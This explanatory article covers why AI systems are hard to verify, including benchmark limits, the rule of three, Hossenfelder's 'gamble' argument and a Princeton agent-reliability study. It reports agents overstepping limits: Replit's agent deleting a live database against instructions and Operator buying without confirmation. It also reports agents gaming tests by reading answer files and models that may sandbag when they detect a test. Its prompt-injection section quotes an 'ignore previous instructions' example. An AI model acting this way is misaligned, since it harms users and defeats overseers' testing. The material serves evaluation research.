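# Why AI systems are hard to verify: the gap between benchmark success and reliable real-world performance

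## What it takes to verify an AI system

Verifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means gathering evidence good enough to say that the system will do its job in its intended use. For the systems now in wide use, much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and buyers use to compare systems. Benchmark scores have climbed year after year, but systems with high scores still fail in ways their owners did not foresee. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that relying on modern AI is therefore a gamble. Whether she is right depends on what it would take to verify such a system, and on why the methods engineers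 use for other software are hard to apply to AI.

### How a language model produces an answer

Hossenfelder's argument applies mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The software around the model picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this random choice, the same question can produce different answers. Operators can make the software always pick the most likely token instead, although tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic may still change the result.

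The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that no person wrote. The parameters start at random values. A training program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough for the model to hold a conversation. Further rounds of training make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly.

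Ordinary software gives an inspector much more to work with than an AI system does. A programmer who writes a routine to sort a list can state in one line that it must return the same items in ascending order. A colleague can then read the code and check it against that requirement. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that "software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification".

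Nobody has such a specification for a language model. An inspector can check the few thousand lines of code that run the model, but that code could be correct even if every answer the model gave were false. The model's behaviour comes from its parameters, and no document states what value each parameter should have or what counts as a right answer to every question a user might type. Inspectors therefore have to gather evidence from outside, by putting questions to the system and examining its answers.

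### The benchmark method

Machine learning has a standard way of testing models, which Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes as one simple trick. Researchers split their data in two, let developers do whatever they like with the training part, and rank the resulting models on the test part. Because the test questions stay out of training, a model gains nothing by merely memorising its training examples. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output, from the metric, which turns the model's successes and failures into a number. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, is a typical case. The model writes a short answer to each problem, and a program marks it right if it exactly matches the stored answer. The score is the share of matches.

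People want a benchmark score for what it implies about cases outside the test. A hospital that reads "90% on medical questions" hopes for about the same on its own patients' questions, but can expect that only if the test resembles how the hospital will use the system. Hardt's account gives reason for caution even about the years when benchmarking worked best. When researchers moved image-recognition models from one dataset to another, the models' ranking mostly held but their accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two designs, but a buyer deciding whether to trust a system at all needs the accuracy figure. Regulators rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson and colleagues point out that under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are to help judge the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems.

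A system's score can differ from its performance in use for several reasons, one of which is the difference between capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do in at least some attempts, while reliability is how consistently and predictably it does those things under the conditions of use. A model that solves a hard problem once in twenty tries is capable of solving it but not reliable. An average score can hide this difference, and it also hides the pattern of the failures, as Rabanser and colleagues stress. Two assistants might each handle 90% of refund requests correctly. If the first fails only on refunds in a foreign currency, and on all of them, its owner can send those requests to a person. If the second fails at random, its owner has to check every request.

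Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a developer used to train or test a system and the cases it meets in use. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them would not predict how well a model handles larger, less convenient numbers. Distribution shift can also make a rare failure common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) raises this danger for both deliberate attacks and ordinary changes in the input.

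A test may also measure something other than the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists use the term for tests of things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with readers treating the same score as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation.

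Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also inflate benchmark scores. Developers now train models on huge collections of web pages, which can include popular benchmarks. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely cause. One remedy is to keep test data secret. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun testing models on datasets that it withholds from developers.

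### The rule of three

Suppose a tester has fresh questions that measure the right thing and match how the system will be used. The tester runs the system n times and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, since a system that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually get through 100 without a failure. The tester therefore needs to work out how high the rate could be.

Call the failure rate p. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be so lucky that it happens only 5% of the time:

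(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a run without failures would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at any higher rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, a tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

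Medicine has long used this rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remind surgeons reporting a series of operations without a death that a complication they have not seen may still happen. They advised using it for samples larger than 30. Researchers also use it to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, set out to follow 1,250 patients because finding no liver problems in a sample that size would put their rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

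Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same statistics to AI safety tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 175. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would refuse all 520 prompts about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would do so about 77% of the time, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. More common failures take fewer trials to rule out, and 299 trials with no harmful answers are enough for a rate of 1 in 100.

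Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how much people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a million queries a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means an expected 1,000 failures a day.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. Asking a model 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 runs but samples only 30 situations, and repeating the questions will not reveal a weakness that none of them tests. Questions from a single template or textbook chapter have a milder form of the same problem, because a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes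 accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across all similar questions, which can differ.

The second condition fails even more often. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks, while 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was easy to get. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out companies' private tests, so current practice may be better. However, when NIST announced its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Language models also pose a problem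 that surgeons do not. Kaur notes that a model can detect a test and underperform on purpose, in which case even well-chosen questions no longer reproduce the conditions of use.

### Engineering targets and the limits of testing

Other industries require far lower failure rates than 1 in 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

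Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that such a test cannot be made practical, however ingenious its design. They considered a common requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one observed failure would be weak evidence of the failure rate.

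As a shortcut, engineers often test a program, repair each fault they find, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend held, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but just finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running time.

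Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can't show whether very reliable versions fail independently, because shared failures could be hundreds of times more frequent than independence implies and still not appear in a century of testing. Any plan to make AI safe by having one language model check another is open to the same doubt, because developers train the models on much the same text.

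Butler and Finelli themselves worked out an exception to this argument. Their numbers are so large because a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and each one is a chance to fail. For a system that receives one input a day in use but can be tested on a new one every tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. Many uses of language models look more like this slow system. A company can run thousands of copies at once and collect a million answers quickly. Someone must then decide which answers are right, a burden that Butler and Finelli also mention. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and at a minute of expert attention each, grading them would take one person about 25 working years. Where answers can be checked automatically, as in arithmetic, this work is unnecessary. Another model can also do the grading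 with little human effort, but Hardt warns that such judges favour answers like their own.

Aircraft engineers can work within these limits because testing is only part of their evidence. They can also examine how a system works, and for some components they can prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if the designers planned for them from the start. Nobody designed a language model's parameters to allow them, so verifying the model depends almost entirely on testing. Testing supports only what Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

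Plenty of work requires only modest reliability. A firm that can tolerate one bad answer in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without an error, which it can afford to run. It is harder to find 3,000 independent cases that resemble its own customers' requests, have someone competent grade the answers, and repeat the process when the developer replaces the model.

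## Hossenfelder's argument that relying on AI is a gamble

Sabine Hossenfelder is a theoretical physicist, author and science commentator known for blunt criticism of her own field. Hunter (2025), in *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*, reports that she has published more than 80 peer-reviewed papers and releases five videos a week to about 1.7 million YouTube followers. She was already writing about AI in *What can artificial intelligence do for physics?* (2019), a post on her blog Backreaction. This section reconstructs her argument from her documented statements, and the comparison with gambling is a summary of them, not a quotation.

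This section draws mostly on two of Hossenfelder's videos. Hossenfelder (2024), in *AI's Dirty Little Secret*, wrote of AI systems that "we have no idea why they work as well as they do". In 2025 she released a video on three problems she considers "fundamentally unsolvable". Video Highlight's *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems* and BriefRead's summary under the same title both paraphrase that video, and they agree on the main points. Current models find patterns in particular kinds of data and do badly on other kinds. They hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that read like true ones. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides new instructions in the text a model receives.

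Hossenfelder told Hunter that she uses AI tools herself and finds them good for reading a large literature quickly. She once gave a language model a confusing claim from a decades-old paper and got back the answer that the claim was broken, along with a possible reason. She looked it up and found that the answer was right.

Put together, her statements support an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

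1. The output of an AI system varies by chance.
2. Nobody has a theory that predicts when the output will be wrong.
3. Tests cover only the cases that someone tested.
4. Therefore, each use of the system is a bet.

### Chance

The first premise is true of most language models in use, because the software around them picks each token at random. Researchers can measure how much the results change from run to run, as Rabanser and colleagues did for AI agents.

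Randomness alone does not make a system unreliable, however. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on one number wins once in 37 spins on average. The casino cannot predict any single spin, but it knows the odds well enough to run a business on them. Removing the randomness from a language model would not remove the gamble either. A model that always picks the most likely token can give the same wrong answer every time, and a user who does not know the right answer is no better off. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second and third premises.

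### The missing theory

Hossenfelder's 2024 video was about why very large neural networks, the type of model behind today's AI, often do well on new data. This is a puzzle because standard statistical theory predicts that a model will overfit more as it gains adjustable parameters. An overfitted model has memorised its training data, including the errors and coincidences in it, and does badly on new data.

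The blogger algiegray, in a summary also titled *AI's Dirty Little Secret*, lists a phenomenon called double descent among the video's main points. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* describes how Belkin and colleagues found it. They made models larger and measured the errors on data the models had not seen. As the standard theory predicts, overfitting made these errors grow until the models were large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. In models larger than that, the errors fell again. The researchers saw this in decision trees, a simpler kind of model, and in small neural networks used to recognize handwritten digits.

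Drawing a curve through ten points helps illustrate how this can happen. A formula with exactly ten adjustable numbers can usually fit all ten points in only one way, and that curve may swing wildly between them. A formula with a thousand adjustable numbers can fit them in endless ways, and the fitting procedure may produce a smooth curve that also comes close to new points.

Some researchers think Hossenfelder overstated the mystery. One viewer who works in machine learning objected under the video that the field knows very well why networks do not overfit, and named nine techniques that prevent overfitting. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues in the MLST podcast episode *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that larger models have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, so making a model bigger can even stop it from overfitting.

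If Wilson is right, "no idea" is too strong. But his explanation covers only models' average performance on new data. A hospital that wants to use a model needs to know which kinds of question the model will get wrong, and the hospital can't work that out from a general preference for simple solutions. So the second premise still holds in this narrower form.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a fuller account of the missing theory in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasts AI with technologies whose reliability comes from understanding, such as rockets, whose paths engineers can calculate from physics. AI developers mostly try things at scale and keep what works. They have found some dependable patterns. For example, more computing power tends to improve performance, and a model retrained on new data tends to forget some of the old. But Nguyen notes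 that these patterns usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies on the ground and to the Moon.

A network's developers can write down every parameter and every step of arithmetic, which physicists can rarely do for the objects they study. But the network may have trillions of parameters, combined through many layers of calculation, so nobody can work out from them how it will handle a new question.

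Useful technology has sometimes come before the theory, though. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the work that founded thermodynamics. Engineers learned what worked from experience, including many boiler explosions. Nguyen allows for such cases by separating "epistemic rigor" (scientific understanding) from "operational rigor" (reliable performance in practice). A lack of theory makes reliability harder to establish, but it does not show that a system is unreliable.

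### What tests leave out

Taken literally, the third premise applies to every test. An engineer who loads a bridge with 40 tonnes has tested only one load on one day, but can still conclude that the bridge will carry 20 tonnes tomorrow, because structural theory connects the two cases. Testers of AI systems lack such a theory and often cannot say how far a result extends beyond the questions they asked. Much of the third premise's force therefore comes from the second.

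According to BriefRead, Hossenfelder argues that current models interpolate, filling in between known examples, but do not extrapolate beyond them. She thinks language models are good at summaries and draft emails but struggle with new kinds of task, which limits their use in science. One of her examples, according to Video Highlight, is a failed attempt to generate a video of Jupiter using a vacuum cleaner.

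This rule is hard to apply in advance. Developers train models on much of the public web, so users can seldom tell whether a question lies inside the training data. The difficulty of a question is not a reliable guide either. Nguyen writes that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Their success on research problems is evidence that they can handle at least some new questions, but the error shows that success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones. Researchers call this uneven pattern "jagged intelligence".

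### Hallucination

Language models hallucinate because they build answers from probable tokens rather than looking facts up in a store of records. If a user asks for the birthday of an obscure composer, the most probable continuation is a date, whether or not the composer's birthday appeared in the training data. According to BriefRead, Hossenfelder similarly explains that hallucinations occur when the right answer is missing from the training data or rare in it. A chatbot with a search engine can add web pages to the model's input, but the model still generates its answer the same way.

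Scoring rules can make the problem worse. Benchmarks such as GSM8K give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and a model that declines to answer also gets none. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. Guessing earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing never does worse, however small p is. In the video, Hossenfelder discusses a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that suggests rewarding models for acknowledging uncertainty. One way to do this is to deduct c points for each wrong answer. Guessing then earns on average

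p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a deduction of three points, a model does better to decline unless it has at least a 75% chance of being right. This works only if the model has good calibration, which means that its confidence matches its actual rate of success.

Critics of the proposal replied that users want answers. Hossenfelder sees merit on both sides, according to Video Highlight. According to BriefRead, she does not expect hallucinations to disappear but considers it acceptable to make them less frequent. If fewer hallucinations can be good enough, an occasional false answer does not by itself make a system untrustworthy. People who want to rely on the system need to know how often it hallucinates and what harm each false answer could do them.

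How accurate an AI system needs to be also depends on whom its errors affect. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cites a Times estimate that the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google processes more than five trillion searches a year, or more than 570 million an hour. If every search produced a summary, a 5% error rate would mean about 29 million wrong answers an hour, but not every search does, so the true number is uncertain. The computer scientist David Bader told The Deep View that people should worry about this scale more than about the accuracy rate.

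Someone looking up a film's running time can reasonably accept a 5% chance of error. Across society, the same error rate could lead a great many people to act on false medical or financial information. Hossenfelder's concession is therefore sensible for many individual uses, but it does not settle whether a company should give the system to two billion people.

Users also cannot assume that the hallucination rate falls with each new release. In another video, outlined in TwinMind's *The AI Revolution Hiding in Obscure Research*, Hossenfelder complained that OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more than its GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the comparison shows why a measured rate applies only to the version tested.

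### Prompt injection

A chatbot's operator writes instructions for it, such as "answer questions about our menu and take orders". The software joins these instructions to the customer's message and feeds both to the model as one sequence of tokens. If the customer writes something that looks like a new instruction, the model may follow it. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and then tells the cashier to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A language model might comply with this request, though a human cashier would refuse.

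An attacker can reach a model indirectly by planting instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. Database programmers once had a similar problem with commands hidden in customers' data, which they can prevent by sending commands and data separately. A language model, however, receives both through the same channel. Developers can mark the source of each piece of text and train the model to treat the text accordingly, but the model may still fail to do so.

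Schneier and Raghavan write that companies can block particular attacks once they discover them, but that no general safeguard is possible with today's models. According to BriefRead's outline, Hossenfelder similarly concludes that some measures help but the models will remain untrustworthy for many tasks. Calling the problem "unsolvable" overstates the evidence. Schneier and Raghavan also use the word, but they say nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

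Prompt injection is a bigger problem for verification than hallucination. A tester can estimate how often a model hallucinates by sampling ordinary questions, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one phrase in a million makes a model hand over private data, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time. Unlike the odds in roulette, the model's failure rate therefore depends on who is using it. The rule of three doesn't help here because it assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use.

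Operators can reduce the danger by narrowing what a system does. Schneier and Raghavan recommend that a drive-through agent handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager. Otherwise, they write, "every action becomes a coin flip", even if the result is usually right. An agent without access to the cash drawer cannot give the money away, whatever a customer types. This limits what the operator can lose, but it does not make the model itself more trustworthy.

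### Medicines and human experts

People already rely on many things they do not fully understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it works only in 1971. Until then, doctors prescribed it because it had worked before. Similarly, nobody can work out a surgeon's failure rate by inspecting their brain, so hospitals look at training, examinations and past results. If a track record is enough for aspirin and surgeons, it is hard to see why we should need a theory of how AI works before relying on it.

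This reply defeats any version of the argument in which trust requires full understanding. Aspirin's track record is useful because a tablet sold today contains the same molecule as one sold last year, and the human body has not changed in the meantime. Regulators also approve a medicine for stated conditions at stated doses, and they keep collecting reports of side effects after it goes on sale. By contrast, an AI company may replace its model several times a year, and customers use the same model for recipes, contracts and medical questions. Results from one model or use may therefore not carry over to another.

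According to Nguyen, human understanding generally builds up smoothly from beginner to expert. An examiner who sees a candidate solve a hard problem can therefore assume that the candidate can solve easy ones, so even a short exam reveals a good deal about the candidate's ability. The same inference fails for a model that can prove theorems but misjudges which of two decimals is larger. Human experts also tend to notice when a problem is beyond their ability. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a human cashier can stop and ask the boss, while a language model will usually just decide.

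These are differences of degree. People make careless mistakes too, and some fall for confidence tricks. A company could also freeze one version of a model, restrict it to one task and record its results for years. Its track record would look more like aspirin's, and the lack of a theory would be a much weaker objection.

### Risk and uncertainty

Even if every use of AI is a bet, some bets are worth making. Suppose a shop saves $2 each time a model handles a refund request, but loses $50 each time the model gets one wrong. If the failure rate is p, the average gain per request is

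2 − 50p

dollars. The shop comes out ahead as long as p is below 4%. At a failure rate of 1% it gains $1.50 per request, and it can set some of that aside to cover the mistakes. If all the shop knows is that the rate lies somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, the result could be anything from a gain of $1.95 to a loss of $3.

The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for situations where people know the odds and "uncertainty" for those where they do not. In one of his examples, some champagne bottles burst during production. Nobody can say which ones will burst, but the proportion is nearly constant, so a producer can treat the lost bottles as an ordinary cost. A business that faces too few such losses to average them out can buy insurance, because the insurer can combine the losses of many businesses.

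Knight's method depends on grouping cases that are similar enough for past frequencies to predict future ones. The odds in roulette follow from the design of the wheel, while those for champagne come from counting bottles. A decision unlike any earlier one has no past cases to count. Nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate from its parameters, so it has to come from counting. The shop in the example could run 300 past refund requests through the model. If it found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1%, well under the break-even point. That would turn uncertainty into risk, provided that future requests resemble past ones and the model stays the same.

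Insurers also need losses that do not all happen at once. House fires in different cities are nearly independent, but a thousand companies that use the same language model share its weaknesses. One faulty update or newly discovered prompt injection could hit them all in the same week. An insurer might know the average failure rate accurately and still be unable to pay the claims.

Hossenfelder's conclusion can therefore be read in a weak or a strong form. The weak form is that any use of AI could go wrong, which is true of every tool and gives nobody a reason to avoid it. In the strong form, users do not know the odds of failure and have no good way to find them out, which would set AI apart from aspirin and champagne. Evidence can settle whether the strong form is true for a particular system and use.

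For each system and use, the evidence has to show whether someone can set an upper bound on the failure rate beforehand, and whether that bound holds for the cases the system then encounters. If both are true, relying on the system is a risk in Knight's sense, and its owner can decide whether that risk is acceptable. If either is false, the strong form of Hossenfelder's argument holds for that use, even if the system has a high benchmark score. The odds matter much less when a user can easily check each answer before acting on it, as Hossenfelder did with the decades-old paper.

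## Running the same task repeatedly: the Princeton study of agent reliability

Hossenfelder's first premise is that an AI system's output varies by chance. To measure how much it varies, Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University gave AI agents the same tasks several times. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, over many steps. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone notices.

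Rabanser and colleagues argue that the right tests could have revealed weaknesses in three AI products before release. A coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. New York City's official chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Testers could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether Replit's agent still obeyed it. However, the team reached its conclusion about the three products in hindsight and did not run its tests on them.

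### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and where it will run. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify these things for an AI agent. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, for example, or come across web pages that no tester thought of. The team therefore looked for properties that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways, and settled on four:

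- Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well it keeps working after changes that should not matter, such as a brief tool failure or a differently worded request.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks the rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

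Twelve metrics measure these properties on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One always solves the same 60% and always fails the rest. The other has a 60% chance of solving any task each time it tries. A benchmark that runs each task once would score both at about 60%.

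Two other measures separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For the steady agent, extra attempts make no difference, so pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. For the erratic agent,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 99%

pass^5 = 0.6^5 ≈ 8%

Pass@5 is the useful figure for a programmer who can generate five drafts and use an automatic test to find one that works. An airline would care more about pass^5, since its customers expect the same request to get the same treatment every time.

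Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a metric called outcome consistency. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. The steady agent therefore has a true outcome consistency of 1. The erratic agent's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

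Testers do not know p, so they estimate it from the share of runs that succeed. With only five runs, this makes inconsistent agents look better than they are. If the erratic agent succeeds in two or three of its five runs, it scores 0.04 on that task, which is correct. If it succeeds in one or four, it scores 0.36, and if it succeeds in none or all five, it scores 1. No result can give a score below 0.04, so chance can only raise the score. Averaged over many tasks, the erratic agent would score about 0.23.

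This bias follows a simple rule. If C is the true consistency and K is the number of independent runs, the average estimate is

C + (1 − C)/K

For the erratic agent, this is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or 0.232. With 50 runs per task, it would fall to about 0.06. The steady agent scores 1 regardless of the number of runs, so using few runs makes the gap between the two agents look smaller.

The study's first version had a larger problem. A mistake in the formula gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. An agent that solved a task four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that solved it three times. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores of 30% to 75% under that formula. Those figures amount to the share of tasks on which all five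 runs agreed, so they are not comparable with the corrected scores.

### How the team tested the agents

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions are simple for people, who typically get more than 90% of them right, but take an agent several steps, such as finding a web page, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. The study used 165 GAIA questions, and a program compared each answer with a stored correct answer.

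The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In the airline tasks the team used, a simulated customer makes a request, such as switching to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the booking, follows the airline's rules and changes the database. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as the benchmark specifies.

Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the team used the remaining 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the corrected set, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. Wrong answer keys also distort measures of confidence by making an agent that is rightly sure of its answer appear overconfident.

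The Princeton researchers also had to fix problems with GAIA. While checking their software, they found that agents could read a file containing the correct answers, and that some folder names revealed which benchmark the agents were taking. In many cases, agents had gone straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The team closed these loopholes before producing its final results.

Each agent attempted every task five times without changes. The team then varied the conditions:

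- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each task in five ways that imitated casual typing, with abbreviations and minor spelling mistakes.
- The test software made 20% of tool calls run into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- The software changed the format of data without changing its meaning, for example by writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. GPT-4o read records of the runs and looked for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission. In their post about the study, Rabanser and colleagues say they chose the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress would not influence the choice.

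### Why results vary at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, and the results still varied. Users cannot change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so some of the usual randomness may have remained in those models' results.

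In the other models, one cause is the way computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010, so the order of the additions changes the total. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling at the time.

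The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text that follows. If an agent is writing a search query at that point, the new query can bring back different web pages, and the two runs can end with different answers.

The agents' surroundings can also vary between runs. Web pages may change during a GAIA task, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may word a reply differently. The consistency scores therefore measure the whole set-up, not just the model. A developer could remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but that would not necessarily make the answers correct, because an agent that gives the same wrong answer five times also has perfect outcome consistency.

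### Consistency and robustness

On Princeton University's dashboard, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. Correcting for the five-run bias, assuming independent runs, lowers the range to about 0.44 to 0.84. For comparison, an agent that solved each task 90% of the time would have a true score of 0.64. An agent can score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80.

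The team also compared the agents' actions from run to run. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time (scores of 0.77 to 0.90), but the order of those actions varied more (0.58 to 0.78). An airline agent might always look up the booking, check the fares and message the customer, but do so in a different order each time. The result may be the same, but the varying order makes the agent harder to audit. Judging by the scores, running time, number of tool calls and similar measures of resource use typically differed from their average by about 20% to 40%.

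Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more in how they solve it.

The agents coped well with faults and changed data formats. In each of these tests, 13 of the 15 kept at least 90% of their normal accuracy. But the fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent gets an error. The first, second and third retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail only about 10% of the time. An agent would therefore get an error in about 2% of calls.

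Rewording the task reduced accuracy more. Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, and the agent with the highest overall reliability kept 84%. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On GAIA, the same kind of misreading can start the agent on the wrong web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

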